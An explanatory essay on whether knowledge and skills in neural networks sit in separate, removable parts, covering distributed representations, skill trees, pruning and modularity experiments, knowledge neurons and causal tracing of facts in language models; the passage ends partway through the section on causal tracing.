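# Is knowledge in neural networks stored in separate, removable parts, and would removing a part rule out behaviours?

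## What a network stores, and what it would take for it to sit in one removable part

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers gradually, from examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are neural networks with billions of these numbers. After training on a large amount of text, they can recall facts, translate, do arithmetic and write software. Some also have abilities their developers don't want them to have, such as helping someone make a weapon. An obvious remedy is to find and remove the part of the network responsible.

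Whether removing part of a network can rule out a behaviour depends on how the network stores what it has learned. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) write in *On the creation of narrow AI* that if different tasks used separate sets of neurons, turning a broad system into a narrow one would be trivial, since an engineer could delete the neurons for the unwanted tasks and keep the rest. They add that the situation often seems more complicated.

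### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is made of artificial neurons, each of which holds one number at a time, called its activation. In the simplest networks, neurons are arranged in layers, and connections run from each layer to the next. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one neuron's activation raises or lowers another's. To get its own activation, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and usually applies a threshold, so that a small total counts as zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* concludes that, because all the neurons do nearly the same calculation, whatever a network can do must come mainly from its weights.

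A network's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations change with every input. A model processing a cake recipe still stores the capital of France in its weights, though its activations at that moment may not reflect it. Removing knowledge for good therefore means changing the weights or permanently blocking the activations that depend on them.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is about 0.69 for a probability of one half, about 0.11 for nine tenths, and zero for a probability of one. Gradient descent starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss on one batch of text after another. For each weight w, it calculates the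 slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss L would rise if w rose slightly, and replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size.

This rule does not specify where in the network an improvement should go. Training on a sentence about Paris can slightly change a great many weights, and so can training on the next sentence, about cheese. Michaud and colleagues note that in their own small networks, nothing favours confining the machinery for a task to particular neurons unless the experimenter adds a term to the loss. Separate parts may still form if they happen to help prediction.

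### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the standard design for language models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) follow a single token through it in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The model first converts the token into a vector, a list of numbers. At this stage the vector carries only context-free information, enough to guess that "pie" often follows "apple". It then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, a plain layer of neurons like those above.

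An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, if "mud" and "fish" came earlier, heads can add information from them to the vector for "bank", so that it represents a riverside rather than a lender. The MLP layer works on each token position separately. After the last block, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

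What joins these parts is the residual stream, the running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of it that later work has largely kept. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is simply a sum:

stream = starting vector + everything the heads have added so far + everything the MLP layers have added so far

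*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also states, as a formal proposition, that the stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions.

Removing a head is mechanically easy because the stream is a sum, so only one term drops out. Researchers routinely do this, and call it ablation. They set a component's output to zero, or to its average, and see what changes. But every later layer takes the altered sum as input, so the damage can appear many layers after the head that was removed.

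Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a fifty-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the dimensions they write to by a hundred to one. No single dimension is special, because rotating the whole stream, together with the weight matrices that touch it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

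A unit is whatever piece of a network someone is trying to locate or remove. It may be a weight, a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. It may also be something that isn't a component of the architecture, such as a direction in activation space that spans many neurons.

### Facts, skills and behaviours

People who talk about removing "knowledge" from a model may mean facts, skills or behaviours. A fact links particular things, as in "Paris is in France" or "Michael Jordan played basketball". A skill is a procedure, such as addition, that gives correct answers on inputs the model has never seen. A behaviour is what the model does on a given input. Facts and skills produce behaviours, but many different combinations of them can produce the same behaviour.

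A network might answer 7 to 3 + 4 because it has stored that sum in a table, or because it can add, and the answer alone does not show which. Beckmann and Queloz describe networks that change from the first to the second. In what researchers call grokking, a small network apparently just memorises its examples for much of its training, then switches abruptly to a more compact method that also works on examples it has not seen. One such network, trained on clock arithmetic, ended up with a method based on Fourier transforms, which break numbers into waves. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite this method as one that researchers understood only in retrospect. To remove the arithmetic from such a network, someone would need to find scattered table entries before the switch and a single mechanism after it. The search is even harder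 in large models, because rote mechanisms persist alongside the general ones.

Behaviour can also change while the knowledge stays in place. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they held the activation along that direction at ten times its normal maximum, the model, asked about its physical form, said it was the bridge. No weights had changed, and the model had lost no facts about itself or about bridges. Similarly, a model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it. Refusing is a learned pattern of behaviour across many inputs, and it may have its own units, separate from the knowledge it governs.

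### Two pictures of storage

If storage is local, each body of knowledge has its own units. The extreme version is the "grandmother neuron", a single cell that fires when someone thinks of their grandmother. A more plausible version gives each body of knowledge a cluster of units, which an engineer could remove while leaving the rest of the network intact. If storage is distributed, each item is a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many items, so there is no separate part to remove.

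The view that knowledge is distributed across a network comes from connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that set out to explain mental abilities with neural networks. The classic statement of this view is a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), *Distributed Representations*. It includes an experiment directly relevant to removing parts of a network, in which a small network learned to connect twenty written words to twenty randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of twenty neurons. The layer had enough neurons to use a separate one for each word, but in the trained network each neuron helped represent many words.

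After long training, the network was right 99.9% of the time. The experimenters then removed one neuron from the middle layer, which typically raised the error rate slightly for several words. If each word were stored in its own neuron, the removal would have wiped out one word and left the other nineteen untouched. In 10,000 tests with a neuron missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

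Their next experiment is more worrying for anyone hoping to delete knowledge from a network. They added random noise to every connection of the middle layer, which reduced performance from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network. It recovered much faster than it had originally learned from the same level. It also improved on words left out of the retraining, even though the pairings were random and one word gave no clue to another. Hinton and colleagues called this a signature of distributed storage. Every weight helps to encode every word, so repairing the weights for some words repairs them for the others. The experiment added noise to a whole layer rather than removing a targeted part, and the network was tiny by modern standards. The result therefore suggests a mechanism that might also operate in language models, but doesn't show how strong it would be there.

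A network might spread what it stores across many neurons, rather than keep items apart, partly because this is more efficient. Suppose that each neuron responds to anything inside its own zone of a space with k dimensions, and that n neurons have overlapping zones of radius r. The precision with which the neurons jointly locate a point grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times more precise, even though each neuron on its own becomes less precise. The gain holds only while few things are present at once, because the patterns for many things become hard to tell apart.

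Distributed patterns also help a network generalise. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the change in weights also raises its estimate that gorillas like onions. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton counts this as an advantage, because new knowledge about one concept automatically affects what the network holds about similar ones. This sharing is a fair part of what makes the network useful, but it also means that an engineer trying to delete a fact about chimpanzees will alter what the network holds about similar animals.

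Knowledge could be stored in separate modules and still be distributed within each one. Hinton and colleagues expected this arrangement, with different modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures. They described it as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". If language models are like that, an engineer might be able to remove a broad domain cleanly but have no way to remove a single fact within it.

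In modern networks, single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and some representations seem to span several layers, according to a review by Sharkey and colleagues that draws on some thirty researchers. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties or things it distinguishes) than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked this out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small models built for the purpose. It remains unsettled whether superposition is the correct account of large models or merely a useful one.

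Two skills are entangled when they depend on the same units, so that removing one damages the other. One cause is superposition, where unrelated skills share neurons only because the network has too few to give each skill its own. A better choice of unit might separate these skills. Two skills may also share units because both need the same step. Bookkeeping and long multiplication both need addition, for example, so no choice of unit will separate bookkeeping from addition.

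### Skill trees and their subtrees

That last example suggests that skills have an order. A skill tree is an ordering in which each complex skill is built from simpler ones below it. Long multiplication depends on single-digit multiplication, addition and keeping columns straight, and each of these depends on recognising digits. A subtree consists of one skill, all the simpler skills it depends on, and the units that carry them out.

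Michaud and colleagues built an artificial version in which the ordering is known exactly. Each simple task is to decide whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of ones and zeros is odd or even. A composite task is to decide the same for several of those sets of positions taken together, and a network can solve it by combining the answers to the simple tasks. A composite task and its simple tasks form a skill tree. The researchers trained networks on two skill trees with no positions in common, which are the trees one would most expect to end up in separate neurons.

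Ordinary skills share components, so they don't form a tree in which each twig hangs from only one branch. Addition, for example, is part of long multiplication, adding up a bill and working out someone's age. Removing long multiplication along with every skill it depends on would therefore remove the other two as well. An engineer could remove only the top step, which combines the partial results, but everything that step developed from would remain.

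One neuron feeds many others, and whatever an attention head adds to the residual stream is available to every later layer, so the network's wiring is not a tree. A skill tree can therefore describe accurately which skills depend on which without showing where the network stores them. Two skills from distant branches may share neurons through superposition. A skill that two others depend on may be stored once and shared, or the network may have learned a separate copy for each. Whether a given subtree has its own units is an empirical question.

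### Four conditions for a removable part

Knowledge is localised enough to be removed when a small set of units carries it and those units meet four conditions.

The parts that store a piece of knowledge have to be necessary for it, so ablating them should remove it. A car's fuel gauge gives accurate information about the tank, yet the car runs just as well with the gauge broken. Similarly, networks contain parts that carry information the model doesn't use. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, which the model may not use to produce its answer.

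The units that store a piece of knowledge should also do little else. If one fuse powers both a doorbell and a freezer, the doorbell needs that fuse, but pulling it won't switch off the doorbell alone. In a network, this problem is called entanglement. Removing the units that a piece of knowledge depends on also damages other abilities, which experimenters will detect only if they test a wide enough range of those abilities afterwards.

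A third requirement is that no working copy of the knowledge exists elsewhere in the network. Strictly speaking, this follows from the requirement that the part be necessary, since a part with a full stand-in is not necessary. It still needs separate testing, because a test of necessity usually tries only one way of eliciting the knowledge. Once the units are removed, a model may fail a question in the wording used to find them, but answer it correctly in another wording, or in French, using units that nobody touched.

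Finally, the rest of the network must not be able to rebuild the knowledge easily. If you tear the seven times table out of the exercise book of a child who can add, the child can write it out again in a few minutes. The page met all the other conditions, since it was the only copy and had nothing else on it. The retrained network of 1986 also fails this condition, and is a more awkward case because it recovered words that nobody was trying to teach it.

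All four conditions are matters of degree, and meeting one more fully can make another harder to meet. Without the requirement that the set be small, the definition would be empty, because the whole network is necessary for everything it knows and leaves no copy outside itself, yet deleting it would not count as removing one skill. Between a single neuron and the whole network, removing a larger set is more likely to remove spare copies and the material for rebuilding the knowledge, but also more likely to remove something else. Even a removal that met every condition would eliminate a behaviour only if the model could not produce the same output by other means.

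## Checking whether skills come in separate pieces that form trees

Removing a skill in one piece makes sense only if the skill is a single unit that a network either has or lacks. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn skills as such units, an idea it calls the quantization hypothesis. Each unit, or quantum, is an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill.

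### Learning in jumps

The hypothesis is meant to explain why the average loss of large models falls smoothly and predictably as they grow, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud's group suggested that a network learns each quantum whole or not at all, starting with the ones it can use most often. Each sudden gain is small compared with the total, so the average over a great many gains looks smooth.

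The mathematics is short. Suppose the k-th most used quantum helps with a fraction p_k of all predictions, and that these fractions follow a power law:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly use falls off, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the fractions add up to one. Suppose also that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that its loss is b before the network learns that quantum and a lower value, a, afterwards. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of predictions that need a quantum it lacks. That share is the sum of p_k over every k above n. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

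L_n ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α·ζ(α+1))] · n^−α

The avoidable part of the loss therefore falls as a power of n. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the avoidable loss falls as the same power of size. For Pythia, a family of open language models, the measured exponent was about 0.083. With that exponent, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the avoidable loss.

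Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 separate tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, and the average over all 500 fell smoothly. Real language models fit the hypothesis less well. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The hypothesis is consistent with this if most tokens depend on many quanta at once, but allowing for that makes it harder to refute. The researchers concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

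They also tried to find the quanta of a real model by clustering its gradients. The gradient for one prediction is the list of slopes ∂L/∂w, one for each weight. If a model uses the same machinery for two predictions, the same weights should matter in the same way, so the two gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model had given a probability above 90%, leaving out tokens it could have copied from earlier in the text. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and used the angles to sort the tokens into 400 groups with similar gradients.

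Many of the groups made sense. One contained places where the model had to continue a numerical sequence, although the numbers differed. In most groups, the model was predicting the same token each time, usually for a coherent reason. If the hypothesis is right, group sizes plotted from largest to smallest on a logarithmic plot should fall with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which is within the researchers' estimated error of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because the same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial dataset, where the true slope was −1.4.

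Even perfect clusters would not show where a skill is stored. In a network with only two weights, one skill could have the gradient (1, 1) and another (1, −1). These gradients are at right angles, so the algorithm would treat the skills as unrelated. Yet both skills depend on both weights, and deleting either weight could damage both. Similarly, a sharp drop in the loss shows when the network learned a skill, but the drop could come from a small, coordinated change to every weight.

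### Skills that build on simpler ones

In the 2023 model, quanta are independent of one another, though its inventors suspected that a hierarchy of dependencies would be more realistic. In 2025 Michaud and colleagues built such a hierarchy into the odd-or-even tasks described earlier and called the result compositional multitask sparse parity.

Each input is a string of ones and zeros. The first m are control bits, which select the task, and the other n are task bits. Each control bit has its own fixed set of k positions among the task bits, and no two sets overlap. The answer depends only on the task bits in the sets belonging to control bits that equal 1. It is 1 if an odd number of those task bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. In a simple task, one control bit equals 1, and in a composite task, several do.

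This example has three control bits, numbered 0 to 2, and six task bits. Control bit 0 covers positions 1 and 4, control bit 1 covers positions 2 and 6, and control bit 2 covers positions 3 and 5. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1, the answers are as follows.

| Control bits | Task | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | {0} | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | {1} | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
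| 0 0 1 | {2} | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | {0,1,2} | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |

The composite answer also follows from the three simple answers, which are 0, 1 and 1. These contain an even number of ones, so the composite answer is 0. A network can use this shortcut but doesn't have to.

The main experiment used four control bits with four positions each, so the composite task was to find the parity of 16 bits. When the training data mixed the four simple tasks with the composite one, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically within the first 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion examples, even though by then they had seen five times as many composite examples as the networks trained on the mixture.

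This is probably because a network with two hidden layers works out the simple parities in one layer and combines them in the next, so it never has to learn the parity of 16 bits directly. As expected if this is right, networks with a single hidden layer did worse on the mixture. They learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. But they still learned faster than networks trained on the composite task alone, even though they had no later layer to combine the simple parities, so some of the benefit of the simple tasks must come from something else.

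The experiment is good evidence that the order in which a network learns skills can form a tree, but it doesn't show that the finished network is built the same way. A child who learned to read by sounding out letters may later recognise whole words, and could then still read if she forgot the sounds. Michaud's group also stress that the task is contrived, and that developers can train many narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, without first teaching them a broad range of other things.

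### Pruning one of two skill trees

The same group then tried to remove a skill tree. They trained networks with two hidden layers on the two trees mentioned earlier, which share no positions. One tree consisted of the simple tasks {0}, {1} and {2} and their composite {0,1,2}, and the other of {3}, {4} and {5} and their composite {3,4,5}. They wanted to keep {0,1,2} and remove {3,4,5}.

To decide which neurons to remove, the researchers gave each one an ablation score:

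s_g = | E[ L(f(x; θ), y) − L(f(x; θ*_g), y) ] |

Here g is the group of weights into and out of one neuron, along with its bias (a constant added to the neuron's total input). The symbol θ stands for all the network's weights, and θ*_g for those weights after ablating group g. The network's output on input x is f, the right answer is y, and E is an average over examples of the task to keep. The score is the size of the change in loss on {0,1,2} from ablating one neuron. The researchers pruned the neurons with the lowest scores first.

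The networks were densely wired, with no visible structure. Some neurons had high scores for tasks in both trees, and accuracy on {0,1,2} fell quickly during pruning. The researchers then trained the pruned networks on {0,1,2} for another 1,000 steps. This is too little to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery meant that some of what the network had originally learned had survived. They pruned as much as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on {0,1,2}. A little training could then often restore part of {3,4,5} as well.

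The random seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run, strongly affected how entangled the two trees were. Pruning permanently removed {3,4,5} from some networks, but it came back in others trained on the same tasks. This is a problem for anyone editing a large model, because they have only one training run and can't know in advance whether what they prune will come back.

Removal became much cleaner after extra training with a group-sparsity penalty, known as the group lasso:

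R(θ) = Σ_g √( Σ_{i∈g} θ_i² )

The square root is the length of one neuron's list of weights, and the penalty adds up these lengths across neurons. Two neurons with lengths 3 and 4 give a penalty of 7, while one of length 5 and one of length 0 give a penalty of 5, although the squared lengths add up to 25 in both cases. The penalty therefore favours setting all the weights of some neurons to zero over shrinking every neuron a little. The researchers trained each network for 10,000 steps to minimise L + λR, with λ = 0.001, using only examples of {0,1,2}. The wiring became sparse, and the researchers could prune further and could no longer recover {3,4,5} at any level of pruning.

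The penalty created a boundary rather than revealing an existing one. It shrank the weights that only {3,4,5} needed, because nothing in the training data required them. This suits someone who wants a narrow model. Someone who wants to remove one behaviour and keep thousands of others would need training data that covered all of them, since the penalty also erodes useful skills that the data leave out. Michaud's group note that their pruning method was simple and that a better one might separate the skills without the penalty. They had similar trouble when they pruned a language model.

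### The decision tree hidden in a network

Aytekin (2022) showed in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* that any neural network can be rewritten as a decision tree that gives exactly the same answers. A decision tree here is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a formula for the output. Readers could easily mistake this mathematical equivalence for evidence about skills.

The idea is clearest for ReLU neurons, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise. On any input, each neuron is either on or off. Once that pattern is fixed, the network only multiplies and adds. For example, a network with one input x and two neurons, A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, x − 2), could output A − 2B. Its tree branches first on whether A is on and then on whether B is on, which gives up to four endings, or leaves.

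| Is A on? | Is B on? | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | none | – |
| Yes | No | 0 < x ≤ 2 | x |
| Yes | Yes | x > 2 | 4 − x |

No input reaches the leaf where B is on and A is off, since x cannot be above 2 and below 0 at once. Aytekin also found impossible leaves in the tree for a small network trained to approximate y = x², and removing them cut the tree from 16 leaves to 5. A layer of d neurons can give up to 2^d leaves, so even a single layer of 64 neurons can give too many to list.

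Suppose an engineer wants to delete the behaviour on inputs between 0 and 2. The output there comes from A, which has an output weight of 1. Setting that weight to zero makes the output zero between 0 and 2, but it also changes the output above 2 from 4 − x to 4 − 2x, because both leaves use the same weight. The tree lists every combination of the network's weights separately, which is why Aytekin calls it an "unfolding" and why it takes more numbers to store than the network does. A branch can easily be cut from the chart, but no separate store of knowledge in the network corresponds to it. The questions in the tree are not skills either, since each is only a test of whether some weighted sum of the inputs is positive.

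### Clusters of connected neurons

If skills did have their own neurons, the wiring might show it. Neurons that work together should have strong connections to one another and weak ones to the rest. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, looked for such groups in small image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into groups X_1 to X_k. They scored each division by its normalised cut:

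n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i, and vol(X_i) is the total strength of the links at each neuron in the group, summed over its neurons. Each term is the share of a group's link strength that leads outside it, so a low n-cut means the groups are well separated. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered the shuffled networks too.

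Filan and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of pictures and pruned away 90% of the weights. On handwritten digits, seven of the ten networks each had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its own shuffled versions. All ten did on pictures of clothing, but only one did on small photographs. The effect was small even where it was reliable. With four groups, the clothing networks had an average n-cut of 1.88, which means that about 47% of a typical group's connections led outside it, compared with about 50% for the shuffled networks. The researchers called the networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

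The clustering seemed to come from learning. Networks trained on random images with random labels became more clustered than their shuffled versions when they memorised the labels, but generally not when they failed to. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the earlier paper, also tested tasks that could be split into parts. One task was to give the last digit of the sum of two different digits shown side by side, so that a network could process each half separately. Networks trained on this task were more clustered, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks shown two digits of the same class. Large image classifiers trained by other researchers were also more clustered than nearly all of their shuffled versions.

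Removing a cluster found in the wiring is useful only if the cluster does a particular job. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by switching off clusters and comparing the damage with that from random groups of the same size in the same layer. More clusters than expected were very important to the network's accuracy, but in many of the networks the typical cluster was no more important than a random group. The clusters did not correspond to categories either. If they had, switching one off would have hurt some categories, such as cats or ships, far more than others. The damage was usually no more uneven than for random groups, and often less, so an engineer could not have made a network stop recognising cats by deleting one cluster. A single image could, however, strongly excite many neurons in a cluster at once, so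 those neurons probably responded to some shared visual feature.

Later work clusters neurons by their activity instead of their wiring. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the activity of every neuron in three Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on a varied set of prompts. An algorithm then sorts the neurons and prompts together into modules. It moves one neuron or prompt at a time, trying to make each module's neurons as active as possible on that module's prompts without letting any module become tiny. The resulting modules had recognisable topics and were better separated than those found by standard clustering methods.

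This is useful for mapping a model, but it is weak evidence that skills are separable. The algorithm has to put every neuron in exactly one module, so the modules wouldn't overlap even if the network were thoroughly entangled. Yu and colleagues say that earlier searches without this rule found sets of neurons that overlapped considerably. A neuron can also be active on a topic without being necessary for it.

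### Subnetworks for the steps of a task

A more direct approach starts from a known skill and searches for the weights that carry it out. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did this for two-step tasks. In one task, a network sees four pictures, each showing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network has to pick out the fourth. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn one template for the whole arrangement. The researchers call it structural compositionality when each step has its own removable subnetwork.

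The researchers first trained a network until it solved the task almost perfectly, and then froze its weights. Next they trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and deletes the others, to find the smallest subnetwork that could judge "inside" while ignoring "touching". Finally they inverted the mask, which deleted that subnetwork and kept everything else. In a compositional network, the remainder should still be able to judge "touching" but should get worse at "inside". In a network that had learned a template, both judgements should get worse by the same amount.

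The results mostly favoured compositionality, in image classifiers and in a small language model tested on grammatical agreement. In a task that combined touching with the number of shapes, the networks had a small separate part for touching, but what they used for number was more spread out. Mask training is a powerful search that can find apparent structure where there is none, so Lepori and colleagues repeated it on networks with random weights. Three of their results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from these controls. Pretraining on general text made the separation more consistent in the language model, but pretraining on images did not help the image classifiers.

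This is more encouraging for skill trees than the parity experiments, because the parts that separated were steps within one task. But the tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had to know the steps before they could look for them. They also report that Csordás and colleagues (2021) found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a network trained on both. In other tasks, however, the subnetwork that solved some of the problems often failed on others that required the same operations. Those networks apparently had several copies of an operation instead of one shared branch, so deleting one copy would leave the others in place.

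### Broad domains in large language models

The strongest recent evidence for separate parts comes from tests of much larger models on much broader skills. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people.

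Every task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activation between the two problems by how strongly its activation affected the model's preference for one answer over the other. This estimates how much that preference would change if the neuron's activation on one problem replaced its activation on the other. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and compared the lists.

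Tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, against 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disabling the top neurons for one task reduced accuracy on other tasks in its domain by 25.9% on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%. The pattern appeared in all six models, and it held when the researchers kept as few as 0.05% or as many as 5% of the neurons. GPT-2, a much older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a split between language and everything else. The finer divisions therefore seem to depend on a model's ability to reason, and not just on differences in vocabulary between domains.

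| Neurons disabled | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This looks much like the arrangement that Hinton and colleagues expected in 1986, with distributed storage inside separate modules. It seems to conflict with the results from the parity networks, in which even unrelated skills were often entangled. But Han and colleagues measured accuracy with the neurons disabled, while in the parity networks further training exposed the surviving machinery. The drops in accuracy are also far from a full removal. Disabling the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9%, and the models had averaged over 80% in every domain beforehand. Even within a domain, most of the top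 neurons for one task were not among the top neurons for another, so removing a whole domain would mean finding the neurons for many tasks.

The language result is also a reason to be wary of skill trees drawn from intuition. When the top language neurons were disabled, the models made mistakes in grammar and word forms but mostly reasoned as well as before. Language neurons were the only ones with a substantial presence in the early layers, and the researchers suggest that the model parses its input there and passes the result to the reasoning systems. If so, language should sit below reasoning in the tree, and damaging it should also impair reasoning. Since the reasoning tasks were barely affected, either the parsing that reasoning depends on happens in other neurons, or the models can reason without much of the grammar that the disabled neurons handle.

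## Locating stored facts, and whether the location says where to edit

A single fact is much narrower than a domain such as formal reasoning, and easier to test, because a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" has one right answer. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers developed ways to find where a language model stores such a fact, and a way to rewrite it there. Later experiments showed that knowing where a fact is stored helps very little in deciding where to edit it.

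### MLP layers as key-value memories

The search concentrated on the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works like a lookup table. Leaving out constants, the output of a layer with n neurons for an input vector x is

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)·v₁ + f(x·k₂)·v₂ + … + f(x·k_n)·v_n

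The key k_i is the list of weights into neuron i, and the value v_i is the list of weights out of it. The function f turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron therefore adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to how well the input matches its key. For example, a neuron whose key matches text about the Space Needle might have a value that raises the score of "Seattle".

To test this, Geva's group sampled 160 neurons from a model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the texts often shared a last word, while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a neuron's value gave its highest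 score to the token that followed the text that activated it most only about 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but low for a table of stored answers.

A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in that layer. So even if each neuron is a separate record, the answer usually comes from a mixture of records.

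### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They gave each MLP neuron a score:

Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ [∂P(α·w̄)/∂w] dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer. As α goes from 0 to 1, the calculation raises the neuron's activation from zero to w̄ and adds up the effect on P. The total is how much P would fall if the neuron were off and everything else were held fixed. The researchers then compared scores across several wordings of a prompt for the same fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them, which should exclude neurons that respond to wording.

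This left about four neurons per fact. The researchers partly chose that number, because they adjusted their filter until the average was between two and five. The small overlap between facts is better evidence for localisation. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, and two facts of different kinds shared 0.09.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. The neurons clearly matter, but a right answer with a probability of 0.90 would still have about 0.64 after a 29% reduction. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues (2024) found that the same method picks out neurons for grammatical patterns, and that changing these neurons usually shifts the probabilities without changing the model's answer.

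### Tracing one fact through a model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which tests activations by damaging and repairing them. The probabilities below come from an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), whose prompt says the Space Needle "is in the city of".

1. Run the prompt normally and record the activations at every token and layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
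2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors the model starts from, and run the prompt again. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer, put back the activation recorded in the normal run. Let the remaining layers continue from there.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns, then do the same for every other token and layer.

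Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only what the MLP layers had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

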